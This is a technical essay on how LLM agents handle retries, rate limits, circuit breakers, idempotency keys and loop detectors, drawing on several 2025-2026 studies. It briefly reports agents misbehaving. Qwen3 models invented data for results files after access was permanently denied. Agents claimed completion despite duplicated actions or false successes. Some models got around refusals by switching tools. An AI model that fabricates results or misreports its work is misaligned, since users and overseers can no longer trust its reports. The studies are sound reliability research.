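AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns that clients that fail at the same time may also retry at the same time. For example, if a service accepts 20 requests a second and rejects the rest, 100 agents might fail at the same moment. If each agent waits 8 seconds and doubles its wait after every rejection, all 100 retry together after 8 seconds, and the 80 that are rejected retry together 16 seconds later. The last 20 agents get through after 248 seconds, by which time the service has received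 300 retries. It could have served all 100 agents in five seconds if the retries had been spread evenly.

Jitter prevents this by making part of the wait random. With full jitter, each client waits a random time between zero and the formula's value. The 100 agents then return over eight seconds, at an average of 12.5 a second, and nearly all get through on the first retry. According to a 2023 note on Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, most of Amazon's client libraries now support this method.

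Full jitter sometimes produces a wait close to zero. The database company Aerospike points out that this is harmless when a service is briefly busy but wasteful under a fixed quota, because the service rejects any request that arrives too soon. If the refusal includes a waiting time, the client should wait that long plus jitter. Equal jitter makes half of the wait fixed and half random. In the example, the agents would return between 4 and 8 seconds later, at 25 a second, which is slightly too fast for the service.

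Backoff assumes that the client can wait, that it will send the same request again, and that the fault will pass. The software beneath an agent can meet the first two conditions. A model has no clock and does nothing between calls, so to wait it needs a waiting tool or a program that delays the call. If the fault is permanent, ten retries with a wait that starts at 1 second and doubles each time take 17 minutes, and all of them fail.

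### Limits on requests, tokens and keys

Many services enforce rate limits with a token bucket. These tokens are permits and have nothing to do with text. The bucket holds at most *B* permits and gains *r* every second. Each request uses one, and when the bucket is empty, further requests have to wait or fail. In *t* seconds, the service therefore accepts at most

*B* + *rt*

requests. With a capacity of 10 and one new permit a second, a client that has been idle can send 10 requests at once and then one a second.

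Model providers limit text tokens per minute as well as requests, and the token limit matters more as an agent's context grows. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy for agents that share a provider's service. The proxy's default limits for Anthropic are 50 requests and 80,000 tokens a minute, though a particular customer's limits may differ. If an agent's first request contains 5,000 tokens, the token limit allows 16 requests of that size a minute, well below the 50-request limit. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a request contains 40,000 by step 36, so two use up a minute's allowance. By step 76, a single request does.

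Several agents often share one API key, and a rate limit on the key applies to their combined requests. One agent in a loop can then use the whole allowance, and the service refuses the other agents' requests. Separate limits for each agent prevent this but can waste capacity. If 60 requests a minute are divided equally among 11 agents, each is limited to about five, even when the other ten are idle.

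An agent limited to five requests a minute can still make 7,200 a day, so a rate limit alone doesn't end a loop. HiveMind therefore also gives each agent a total token budget. It warns at 85 percent of the budget, and at 100 percent it saves the agent's state and stops the agent.

### The three states of a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker blocks calls to a failing service for a time and then tests whether the service has recovered.

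| State | Treatment of calls | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All calls go through, and the breaker counts failures | Open, if too many fail |
| Open | The breaker refuses every call immediately | Half-open, after a set time |
| Half-open | The breaker lets through one or a few test calls | Closed if they succeed, open if they fail |

HiveMind's breaker opens when at least half of 20 requests have failed. It stays open for ten seconds and then tests the provider with one real request. Ghadge (2024) writes in *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* that circuit breakers make a system hard to test, because they cause it to behave in two very different ways, and that they can prolong an outage by blocking requests the service could still have handled.

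A circuit breaker treats failed calls as a sign that the service is unhealthy, but an agent's calls often fail because the agent made a mistake in the call. If an agent with the wrong file path caused half of the last 20 failures, a breaker that counted every error could cut off all the other agents from a healthy service. HiveMind reduces this risk by counting only rate-limit refusals, gateway errors and dropped connections. An agent that keeps repeating a successful search never opens the breaker, because its calls don't fail.

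An open circuit breaker protects the service, but it doesn't necessarily protect the agent's budget. The breaker rejects a tool call within milliseconds, and the model then needs another paid step to respond. If each step takes three seconds, the model can try three more times before the breaker's ten-second pause ends. Holding the call until the breaker closes would avoid those steps.

### Forty-five requests for one action

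The client library, a gateway between the agent and the service, and the model may all retry the same action, and their attempts multiply as in any layered system. If the library makes three attempts, the gateway makes three for each of those, and the model requests the action five times, the service receives

3 × 3 × 5 = 45

requests for one intended action. The agent's history shows only five tool calls, so a step limit counts five.

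Timeouts can make the layers' retries overlap. If the gateway is still waiting between attempts when the library's timeout expires, the library sends the request again. The gateway may then be retrying two copies at once.

Some research software already has several retry layers. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, the program retried a call up to ten times after rate-limit errors and prompted the model again up to three times after an invalid answer. Each new prompt was a new call with its own ten retries, so one decision could produce up to 44 requests (4 prompts × 11 attempts each). The waits doubled from 2 seconds to a maximum of 120, so ten retries would add about ten minutes to a call. In practice, 436 of the 496 logged errors were invalid or badly formatted answers. The program gave up and used a fallback answer only 20 times, each time because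 one model's provider kept refusing its requests.

The agents in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) could retry up to eight times, with jitter, after rate-limit errors, but this did not stop the model from repeating itself. The agents rarely filled their context windows, and when they did, it was usually because the model kept calling the same tool without success.

Ghadge recommends retrying in only one or two layers. For an agent, the best layer depends on the error, because the client library can wait without using tokens, while only the model can correct a wrong argument. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which describes the program around one agent, assigns a separate response to each kind of failure.

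| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Rate limit with a wait of up to a minute | Wait the stated time, then retry a few times |
| Rate limit with a longer wait | Switch to another model or stop, and inform the user |
| Bad request | Never resend it unchanged; try one repair for each known cause |
| Context too long | Summarize and resend, at most three times |
| No credit left | Never retry |

These rules are an engineer's design, and there is little evidence that such designs work. Woo, Conde and Reviriego's October 2026 survey in *Same Error, Different Recovery* found error handlers in several agent frameworks but no controlled test of any of them. The handler in Google's framework, for example, retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the failure.

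### What models do after a refusal

The wording of a rate-limit message can determine whether a model tries again. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) examined 150 widely used servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Thirty of the servers' rate-limit messages included a suggested next step. In twenty of these, the suggestion was to wait and retry, but none included the name of the call to repeat.

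Xu and Wu then tested five OpenAI models on 24 tasks in which a tool returned a rate-limit error, with three runs of each task. The models could only call tools and had no clock. The task succeeded if the model made the same call again and completed the rest of the step.

| Text of the error | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59 percent |
| The cause alone | 5 percent |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6 percent |
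| The cause and advice to wait a few seconds and repeat the named call | 88 percent |

When the message mentioned a rate limit without naming the call, the models nearly always stopped. Stopping protects the service but abandons a task that one more call would have completed. The vague message led to far more retries, perhaps because it gave the models no reason to stop.

The result for the last message doesn't show that the models backed off, because the test didn't enforce a wait and the repeated call succeeded immediately. The same wording could cause a burst of early retries at an overloaded service. The program can prevent this by delaying the repeated call until the stated time has passed.

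Woo and colleagues also found that many models give up too soon. When a tool reported a brief fault, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases. Yet some models persist when they should stop. In a coding test where a data service permanently denied access, Qwen3-8B made an average of 7.7 requests to it and Qwen3-32B made 3.8. Qwen3-8B also wrote a results file in 33 percent of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50 percent, which they could only have done by inventing the data.

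The researchers then had the software follow the failed call with a message repeating the error and instructing the model to stop and inform the user. In all 12 runs, the agent made one request, reported the problem and wrote no file. Each model had only six tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

The position of such an instruction can matter more than its wording. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95 percent of permanent errors when it received the ordinary error message. The rate fell to 2 percent when the software deleted the failed call and put the error and the instruction in an earlier message. It was 100 percent when the software kept the failed call and put the same text in a new message after it. In the earlier position, even the sentence "Do not call any tool again." failed to stop the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in all 60 cases.

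Better information about the error helped more than better placement. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, the added messages raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. The software inferred the type of each error from its text and gave the right advice for only 30 percent of errors. A program given the correct type of every error raised success by a further 17 to 19 points, although it put its advice in a less effective place. On another benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the added messages made no measurable difference.

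Practitioners also argue that a model may get around a refusal by rephrasing the request or using another tool, but the evidence for this is thinner. *When Tools Fail* (2026) includes runs in which a model kept calling other tools after a permanent failure, when it should have stopped. These runs show that this can happen, but not how often. If two tools use the same service and each has its own rate limit, a model that switches between them can send twice the intended traffic. A single limit on the service would count calls from both tools.

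### Retrying out of the model's sight

HiveMind retries failed requests before the agent receives an error, so the agent doesn't have to interpret it. Agyemang and colleagues built it after running 11 Claude Code agents at once on one Anthropic key. Two agents failed when their connections broke, and a third failed after a gateway error. Each had already used about 45,000 tokens. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

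The proxy runs on the user's computer, and the agents send their model calls to it instead of to the provider. Each call first waits for one of a limited number of slots and for room within the rate limit. The proxy adds half a slot when the average response time is within a target, and halves the number of slots when responses are slow or an error occurs. After a rate-limit refusal, a server error or a broken connection, the proxy waits and sends the call again, so the agent receives only a slow reply.

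HiveMind adds little jitter to its waits. The random part is at most one base interval, so with a base of 1 second, a wait that has grown to 8 seconds lasts between 8 and 9 seconds. Once the wait reaches its maximum, it has no random part. The limited slots compensate by preventing all the retries from being sent at once.

Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind against a simulated provider.

| Agents | Limit on requests per minute | Random errors | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with HiveMind |
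|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100 percent | 0 percent |
| 11 | 60 | 13 percent | 73 percent | 18 percent |
| 20 | 20 | 15 percent | 100 percent | 10 percent |

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the agents without HiveMind never retried and failed at their first error, whereas many client libraries already retry. The researchers didn't test agents that used backoff with jitter. They argue that agents retrying separately would all retry at the same moment, but that describes retries without jitter. The simulation was also harsher than the real incident it was based on. In the test with 11 agents, 73 percent failed without HiveMind, compared with 27 percent in the incident.

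Retries accounted for most of the benefit. When the researchers switched them off in the test with 11 agents, seven agents failed. With only the slot limit on, nine failed. When they removed only the slot limit or only the rate-limit tracking, none failed. Smaller differences mean little, since two agents failed with the complete version in the main test and none did when the researchers repeated the same scenario for this comparison. On two real model servers running locally, every agent finished with or without HiveMind, so those tests showed only that it adds less than three milliseconds per call.

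When the proxy hides errors from the model, the model can't explain the delay to the user or choose another way to do the task. If the proxy waits longer than the client library's timeout, the library also starts retrying. Repeating a model call usually just uses more time and tokens, but repeating a tool call may charge a customer twice.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured the effect of hidden retries on tools that send messages, charge cards or start software deployments. The services were simulated, and Li recorded every action that took effect. When software beneath the model silently retried errors up to three times, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. In many cases, the first attempt had worked and only the reply was lost, so the retry repeated the action before the model could check.

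### Checking whether the action already happened

An agent can check whether an action took effect before repeating it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) builds this check into the software around the tools. After an unclear error, the software waits and looks up the current state. If the action has taken effect, the software reports success. If not, it sends the action again, and if the state is unclear, it checks again.

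The test ran one Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. There were 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. The table gives the share of runs in which an action took effect more than once.

| Task | Faults | Retry without checking | Check before retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Low | 20 percent | 0 percent |
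| Customer account | Medium | 44 percent | 16 percent |
| Customer account | High | 72 percent | 20 percent |
| Invoice | Low | 32 percent | 0 percent |
| Invoice | Medium | 52 percent | 16 percent |
| Invoice | High | 76 percent | 20 percent |

The comparison is biased toward checking, because the prompt for the other method told the model to retry without checking. Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction significant in every setting, but for the customer account at low and medium fault levels, their own test result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. In a separate run, an agent that checked and never retried completed about 80 percent of tasks and repeated actions in 20 percent. The full method, which includes retries, completed about 72 percent and repeated actions in 28 percent. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the retries helped.

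Checking fails if the first request is still on its way. Suppose a request to charge a card times out, and the agent finds no charge. The agent can't tell whether the request was lost and has to be sent again, or is about to take effect, so that sending it again would charge the customer twice. Li proves that no method based only on checking can handle both cases unless there is a known limit on how late a request can take effect.

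Li's experiment covered 25,930 runs and nine models. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked first. When the original request took effect 90 seconds later, they repeated it in 56 percent. In 90 percent of all runs with a repeated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

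Waiting before the check works if the delay is short and known. With the 90-second delay, checking after 60 seconds gave the right result in 43 percent of runs, and checking after 120 seconds did so in 99 percent. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84 percent of runs, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes.

Telling a model that its retries will be checked can make matters worse. Li's software told GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any identical retry. When requests took effect late, the model then asked a human for help in 3 percent of runs, down from 12 percent, and repeated actions rose from 50 to 71 percent. The model relied on the check, which couldn't detect a request still on its way.

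### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique label that the client attaches to a request so the service can recognize a repeat. The service stores the label with the result. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result without acting again. The client can then safely retry without knowing whether the first request was lost, finished or still on its way, provided the service treats both requests as one.

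When Li offered keys for every action that needed one, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28 to 4 percent. The models used keys in 98 percent of the runs with faults, although nobody had told them to. In 432 late-request cases where the agent retried with its original key, no action happened twice. When the first attempt had no key, 68 percent of the retries caused a duplicate. In two cases the model invented a new key for the retry, and both retries caused duplicates.

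The remaining risk is that the client changes the key or the request. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, which returns an error if a request reuses an old key with new details. Ordinary software resends the same request, but a model may reword an email when it tries again. A service with these rules would reject the reworded email if it came with the old key, and would send both versions if it came with a new one.

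Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's name, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. Their software reuses this key when it retries an action itself. If the model later requests the action again with one word changed, or in the next time interval, the key is different and the service treats the request as a new action.

Models can also pick the wrong key when they see more than one. For *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) collected 1,728 decisions about what to do after a tool call timed out. In the main test, the prompt gave the original key and explained that retrying with it was safe. Some versions also showed a second key that gave no protection, as might happen if a log contained a key from another task. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the right key in all 40 decisions for every version. GPT-5.6 Luna's choices depended on how the second key was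 described.

| Description of the extra key | Retried with the right key | Retried with the wrong key | Did not retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The pattern held with new wordings. Luna retried safely in 27 of 120 decisions when the extra key was described as some kind of "recovery key" and in 113 of 120 when it was described neutrally. It never chose the key labelled as unrelated, but that label made it less likely to retry at all. The tests used four simple software tasks, with the models' extended reasoning off, so they show that wording can affect the choice but not how often it does so in practice.

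In a second test, without any keys, Liu and colleagues changed only the order in which the actions were listed. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when it was listed first. A fixed retry rule in ordinary software wouldn't depend on the order of a list.

A model can also score perfectly on a single decision and still act unsafely over a whole task. GPT-5.6 Sol always chose the right key in *RetryBench*, but in Li's longer tasks it repeated 65 percent of the actions that took effect late. Many of Li's services didn't accept keys, and the model often had to find out for itself what had happened.

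The software around the model can remove most of these choices by creating one key for each intended action and attaching it to every attempt. Li's agents completed 99 percent of tasks without a missing or repeated action when keys were available everywhere and software added them automatically. The software still has to distinguish a retry from an action the user wants done twice, such as two identical orders, which need different keys. Keys also don't end loops, so if an agent sends the same payment a hundred times with one key, the customer is charged once but the agent's owner still pays for a hundred steps.

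## Watchdogs and loop detectors

Engineers have long used watchdogs on machines that run unattended. A watchdog is a separate mechanism that stops or restarts a program when the program shows no sign of working properly. Whether it can detect a looping agent depends on what counts as a sign that the agent is working properly.

### A stuck program that keeps reporting

A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in hardware, that restarts the processor when it reaches zero. To prevent a restart, the program has to keep resetting the counter to its starting value. Suppose a heating controller reads its sensors and adjusts a valve ten times a second, resetting a two-second timer at the end of each pass. If the program freezes while it waits for a broken sensor, the resets stop, and two seconds later the timer restarts the controller.

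A watchdog timer detects only missing resets. If the programmer puts the reset inside a loop that waits for a sensor, the resets continue while the controller does nothing useful. To reduce this risk, engineers have each part of the program set a flag when it finishes its job, and the program resets the timer only when every flag is set. This catches a part that has stopped, but not one that keeps finishing a pointless job.

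A watchdog that waits for silence would not detect a looping agent, because the model still replies every few seconds, the tools return results, and the error rate stays low. A user of Google's developer forum reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the model sometimes kept calling a tool for hours, once for 37, and that every call succeeded. The user also reported that 83 requests to the model cost more than £400 in one day. Nobody has verified the account. A watchdog would still be useful for an agent whose program has crashed or is waiting for a tool that never responds.

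### What loop detectors count

The simplest alternatives are limits on steps and time, which work without detecting a problem. By default, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, ends a browser task after 100 actions but doesn't limit the number of turns in a session, according to *Gemini CLI configuration*. The coding agent Koda stops its main loop after 200 steps, according to its source code, koda-core.

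A loop detector looks for repetition in order to act earlier. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes the rules of an open-source coding agent, which compares recent calls and results and can halt the run automatically. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* documents a similar feature in a toolkit for building agents, and OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* documents one in a personal assistant. The coding agent Crush has its rule in the file *loop_detection.go*.

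| Software | Pattern | Threshold | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Same call, same result | 4 times | Yes |
| OpenHands | Same call, ending in an error | 3 times | Yes |
| OpenHands | Two calls with their results, alternating | 6 cycles | Yes |
| OpenHands | Messages in a row without user input | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Identical calls in a row | 5 | Yes |
| OpenRouter | Same call, even with other tools in between | Records at 2, blocks at 3, ends the run at 6 | No |
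| OpenClaw | Same call; for a block, also the same result | Warns at 10, blocks at 20 | No |
| Crush | Same call within the last 10 steps | More than 5 times | Not stated |

The figure for Gemini CLI comes from koda-core, which sets its own threshold at five to match. Google has replaced Gemini CLI with another agent, Antigravity CLI, for non-paying users, according to its release notes.

Small differences between the rules determine which loops they catch. An agent that alternates between two calls never triggers a rule that requires identical calls in a row. Crush's rule also misses this loop, because each call appears exactly five times in ten steps and the rule requires more than five. OpenHands catches it after six cycles. But OpenHands also compares the "thought" that the model writes before an action, so an agent that runs the same command with a newly worded thought each time may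 escape detection.

Some loops consist of repeated text instead of repeated calls. To find them, Gemini CLI cuts the model's output into short pieces, computes a fingerprint of each, and checks how closely together the same fingerprint recurs. *Gemini CLI源码解析*, a Chinese analysis of the source code that may be out of date, gives pieces of 100 characters and a threshold of ten occurrences. Google's code from 2025 also tracks whether the text is inside a block of program code, presumably because code often repeats legitimately.

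A second model can read the history and judge whether the agent is making progress. Google's Gemini CLI uses Gemini 3 Flash for this and the more capable Gemini 3 Pro for a "double check". In KodeAgent, another open-source agent, an observer model checks for loops and stalled plans at a set interval, three by default.

### A reworded search and a slow build

Suppose an agent has to find the year in which a small footbridge opened, and no page on the web gives it.

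| Step | Search | Pages returned | Identical calls | Identical results in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder Bridge opening year | A, B, C | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | year Alder Bridge opened | A, B, C | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | when did the Alder Bridge open | A, B, C | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Alder Bridge date of opening | A, B, C | 1 | 4 |

The agent has learned nothing since the first step, but a detector that looks for exact matches counts four different calls. It also misses the repetition if the model adds a new timestamp or random number to each call. OpenRouter acknowledges this gap and lets developers define which calls count as the same. In its example, a search tool ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces, so "Cats" matches " cats ", but the four searches above would still count as different.

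Comparing only the results would catch this loop at the fourth step. Another approach is to count all searches together. lean_ctx's *loop_detection.rs* puts two search tools and shell commands such as "grep" and "find" into one group with its own limit. The limit stops an agent that keeps rewording its search, but it would also stop one whose research requires that many searches.

A detector can also make the opposite error and flag repetition that is part of the work. Suppose an agent starts a software build that takes 20 minutes and checks its status once a minute. The first 19 checks return "running" and the twentieth returns "finished". If the agent writes no new thoughts between checks, OpenHands' rule fires after four minutes. OpenRouter's default settings would end the run a few minutes later. OpenClaw would warn at the tenth check and block a 25-minute build at the twentieth, but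 the 20-minute build would finish just in time to avoid the block.

OpenRouter recommends exempting a tool that checks a build's status from loop detection. But if the build server crashes and its status remains "running", the agent will keep checking, so the tool needs its own deadline. It would also help if the status showed progress, as in "running, 412 of 900 files compiled", which changes only when the build advances. Elapsed time keeps changing even if the build has stopped, so OpenClaw ignores durations and process numbers when it compares the results of commands.

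Developers can also avoid the problem by giving the agent a tool that returns only when the status changes. Twenty status checks with 30,000 tokens of context per check cost a total of $6 in input at GPT-6 Astra's uncached price, while one call to the waiting tool costs 30 cents.

Repetition can also extend over several runs. OpenClaw evaluates each run separately where it can, so that a scheduled check doesn't carry over counts from earlier runs. This prevents false alarms, but a scheduled job that makes one useless call per run will never reach a threshold.

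### Why a repeated step is not proof

In some programs, a single repetition does prove an endless loop. A closed program receives no input while it runs, and a deterministic one always does the same thing from the same state. If *f* is the rule that turns one state into the next, then

*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Suppose a program's state at step 12 is identical to its state at step 5, including every variable and the position in the code. Step 13 must then be identical to step 6, and step 14 to step 7. The program will repeat the same seven steps forever.

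An agent's state includes its context, which grows with every call. At step 12 the model receives more text than it did at step 5, even if the last call and result are the same, so its next action may differ. The external system may also have changed in ways the result doesn't show, as when a build has advanced but its status is still "running".

Random sampling weakens the inference further. Models usually choose each token partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. At temperature 0, the model always takes its most likely token, but Google sets the main models in Gemini CLI to 1. If an agent repeats its last call with a constant probability *q*, the chance of *n* more repeats is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, and the average number of further repeats is

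*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

An agent with *q* = 0.5 will make one more repeat on average, and an agent with *q* = 0.99 will make 99. Three repeats in a row occur in 12.5 percent of cases with the first agent and 97 percent with the second. Four identical calls are therefore good evidence of a lasting loop, but an agent that was about to recover will sometimes produce them too. (In real agents *q* is unlikely to stay constant, since Gumaan found that a failed call became more likely once it was in the context.)

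The forum user whose agent looped for hours ran the same prompt again a few minutes later, and the agent finished within seconds, so the prompt alone evidently didn't determine the outcome. Another user reported in *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop* that the model endlessly repeated one call with identical arguments at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, the number that makes random choices reproducible. These settings remove most of the randomness, but the context still grows, so the model could still leave the loop later.

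Summarizing the history can make something close to the original proof apply again. An agent with a deterministic model must repeat itself if the summary leaves it with exactly the context it had before and the tools return the same results. OpenClaw has a separate guard for this situation, which is on by default even though the main detector is off. After OpenClaw shortens a context that grew too long, the guard ends the run if the agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result three times.

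### Measuring progress

If repetition is unreliable evidence, a detector could check for progress instead. Some failures to make progress can't be detected from the source code, so a program has to check for them while the agent runs. Hou and colleagues excluded these failures from IAL-Scan. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate a computer's screen, recommends checking for a signal such as a completed milestone or a change in files. The assistant zeptoclaw uses a simple version of this check and raises an alert when the screen stays the same three times in a row.

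A detector that measures progress by changes of state can be wrong in both directions. It would stop an agent that needs to read 40 files before editing one. It would also miss a loop like that of Ash, an agent in *Agents of Chaos* that made no progress but kept changing its files, because its task required writing a new time into a file at every check.

A better measure is the time since the agent last improved on its best result. Suppose a coding agent reduces the number of failing tests from 12 to 7 and then moves back and forth between 7 and 8. The files and the count keep changing, but the best result stays at 7. The watchdog could raise an alarm after 30 steps without a new best. This measure requires a number that reflects the goal, such as the count of failing tests, and an open research question usually doesn't have one.

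The agent's claim to have finished is a poor substitute. In the *CURA* study, 267 of 331 such claims (about 81 percent) were correct, and the share fell as runs became longer. Agents also solved 23 tasks without ever claiming to have finished.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) includes a "no progress" rule in a broader recovery system. The system looks for signs of failure, infers the probable cause, chooses a response, and checks whether the response worked. It treats lack of progress, repeated actions, retry storms and excessive replanning all as signs of a "control-loop failure". But the paper gives no number of steps or other threshold for "no progress", so another developer couldn't reproduce the rule.

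When the program detects such a failure, it can end the loop, make a new plan from an earlier stable point, return a partial result, or pass the problem to a person or a stronger model. Every recovery attempt, even a failed one, counts against a fixed budget of attempts, time and cost, which keeps the recovery system from becoming a loop itself.

The main test used 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools at six levels of injected faults, from none to severe. A second test limited every method to the same number of recovery attempts.

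| Method | Tasks completed, main test | Tasks completed with one recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence without recovery | 70.1 percent | Not tested |
| Retry only | 94.5 percent | 85.3 percent |
| Plan again from the start | 93.8 percent | 88.2 percent |
| Self-healing | 98.8 percent | 94.0 percent |

The advantage came largely from matching the response to the fault. For example, when a search returns outdated information, looking for newer information is more useful than retrying the same search. In a separate comparison, success fell from 99.3 to 95.7 percent without the part that infers the cause of the fault.

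These results don't show that the system recovers from loops. The seven injected faults included timeouts, unavailable tools and contradictory evidence, but no loops. The paper's summary of limitations lists control-loop failures among the faults, but its description of the experiment doesn't. The main test also didn't use a live model, so it couldn't produce loops in which a model repeats a step because of its context. In a small test with a live model, all three recovery methods completed every task.

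### How often the detectors are wrong

A useful evaluation of a loop detector would report its false-alarm rate, which is the share of healthy runs it flags, and its miss rate, which is the share of looping runs it doesn't flag. No one appears to have published either rate for the detectors in OpenHands, Gemini CLI, OpenRouter or OpenClaw. Their thresholds range from 3 to 20 repeats, and it is hard to say which threshold is best without these rates.

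*CURA* used a rule that flagged a run if a sequence of three actions occurred at least three times over more than 40 steps and at most eight of the last 20 actions were new. The rule agreed with a manual review on 12 of 15 long runs, but with so few runs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 93 percent. It raised false alarms when an agent legitimately formatted the cells of a table one at a time, and it missed agents that moved from one wrong approach to another without repeating a sequence.

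*The Mirror Loop* (2025) proposes an alarm for repeated text that triggers when three successive outputs differ very little in meaning and contain almost no new phrases. Comparing meaning could catch the reworded bridge searches. The paper predicts that, in a planned test of 50 sequences, more than 85 percent of the alarms will be correct and more than 80 percent of loops will trigger one. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) defines an early-detection rate and a false-alarm rate for loops within a model's reasoning, rather than for repeated tool calls.

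The evidence on using a second model as a judge is also indirect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well monitors find runs in which an agent wrongly reports success. When each monitor could flag a tenth of all runs, the best model judge found 13 percent of the false successes, compared with about 10 percent for flagging at random. A small program trained on features of the runs found 72 percent, though half of its alarms were false. Loops may be easier to recognize than false success, but a developer should test whether a language model can judge progress before relying on it.

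### Longer tasks make limits less useful

Step and time limits avoid these errors of judgment, but they must allow for the longest legitimate run. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete half of the tasks that take a person 214 minutes. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

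This is human working time, and an agent may be faster or slower. Still, longer tasks usually take more steps, and a higher limit lets a loop waste more. If a loop begins at step *s* and the limit is *N*, the agent wastes

*N* − *s*

steps. At the earlier average of 30 cents a step with summarized histories, a loop that starts almost at once can waste about $60 under a limit of 200 steps and $600 under a limit of 2,000. A detector that fires at the sixth identical call stops the same loop after about $1.80, however high the limit is.

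A limit can also be too high for some runs and too low for others in the same set of tasks. In the *CURA* study, six of the 71 failed runs reached the step limit. Four were stuck in loops and were stopped late, while the other two were still making progress and may have been stopped too early.

A time limit long enough for slow work can also let a fast loop run for many steps. An hour allows three builds of 20 minutes each, but it also allows 1,200 steps of three seconds each. An operator whose agent runs such builds therefore needs a step limit as well as a time limit.

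Some developers now rely less on fixed limits. For example, koda-core no longer has a step limit for helper agents and instead depends on its loop detector, the model's decision to stop, cancellation and the size of the context. A helper that kept rewording its search could get past the detector, but a cap on total spending would still stop it.

A detector is also more likely to raise a false alarm during a longer run. If it has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in every 100 steps, it interrupts about 2 percent of healthy 200-step runs and 18 percent of healthy 2,000-step runs. A rule that works well on short tasks may therefore need a higher threshold or a milder first response on long ones.

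### Stop, restart or ask a person

The mildest response is a warning. The small monitoring tool loopkill only warns by default, because its developer considers a needless warning less harmful than ending a task that is merely slow. OpenRouter can also tell the model that it is repeating itself, refuse the repeated call, or run the next step on a stronger model. The model can keep requesting a refused call, so OpenRouter advises developers to also set a threshold for ending the run.

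Stopping the run is the most reliable way to limit its cost, though scripts and rented machines may keep running. Stopping is the right choice when no further attempt could succeed, as with the bridge whose opening year isn't online. The program should save the history so that a person can see what the agent tried. When OpenRouter stops a run, it closes unfinished calls with an error, which lets the user resume the conversation later. It also keeps the repeat counts, so an agent that returns to the same call will soon trigger the detector again.

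A watchdog restarts a controller because a fresh start often clears a temporary fault. Restarting can also work for an agent, as it did for the forum user whose second run finished in seconds. If each new run had an independent 20 percent chance of looping, the chance of three in a row looping would be less than 1 percent. But if something in the task causes the loop, an agent that restarts with a clean context will loop again. Gumaan's experiments suggest that it helps to replace the failed calls with a short description of what went wrong. For the bridge, the description might be that four searches returned the same three pages and none gave the year.

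The new run also needs a record of actions that took effect, and the program has to count restarts outside the run.

Asking a person makes sense when the alarm could be false or when a restart could repeat an irreversible action. According to Google's *Gemini CLI Changelog*, Gemini CLI shows a message when it detects a loop and offers to switch off detection for the session. This lets the user continue after a false alarm but removes the protection for the rest of the session. Allowing only the repeated call would be safer.

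Google's Antigravity appears to leave a similar decision to the model. An error message that a user posted in *Antigravity is down again* tells the model that its output looks like a loop and it can add a tag if the repetition was intentional. This avoids interrupting the user, but a model that didn't notice its own loop may also misjudge whether to add the tag.

An agent running overnight may have nobody to ask. The program can pause it, which stops the charges for model calls, and send a message showing the repeated call and its latest results. If no one answers before a deadline, the program should end the run and shut down any machines the agent has rented.
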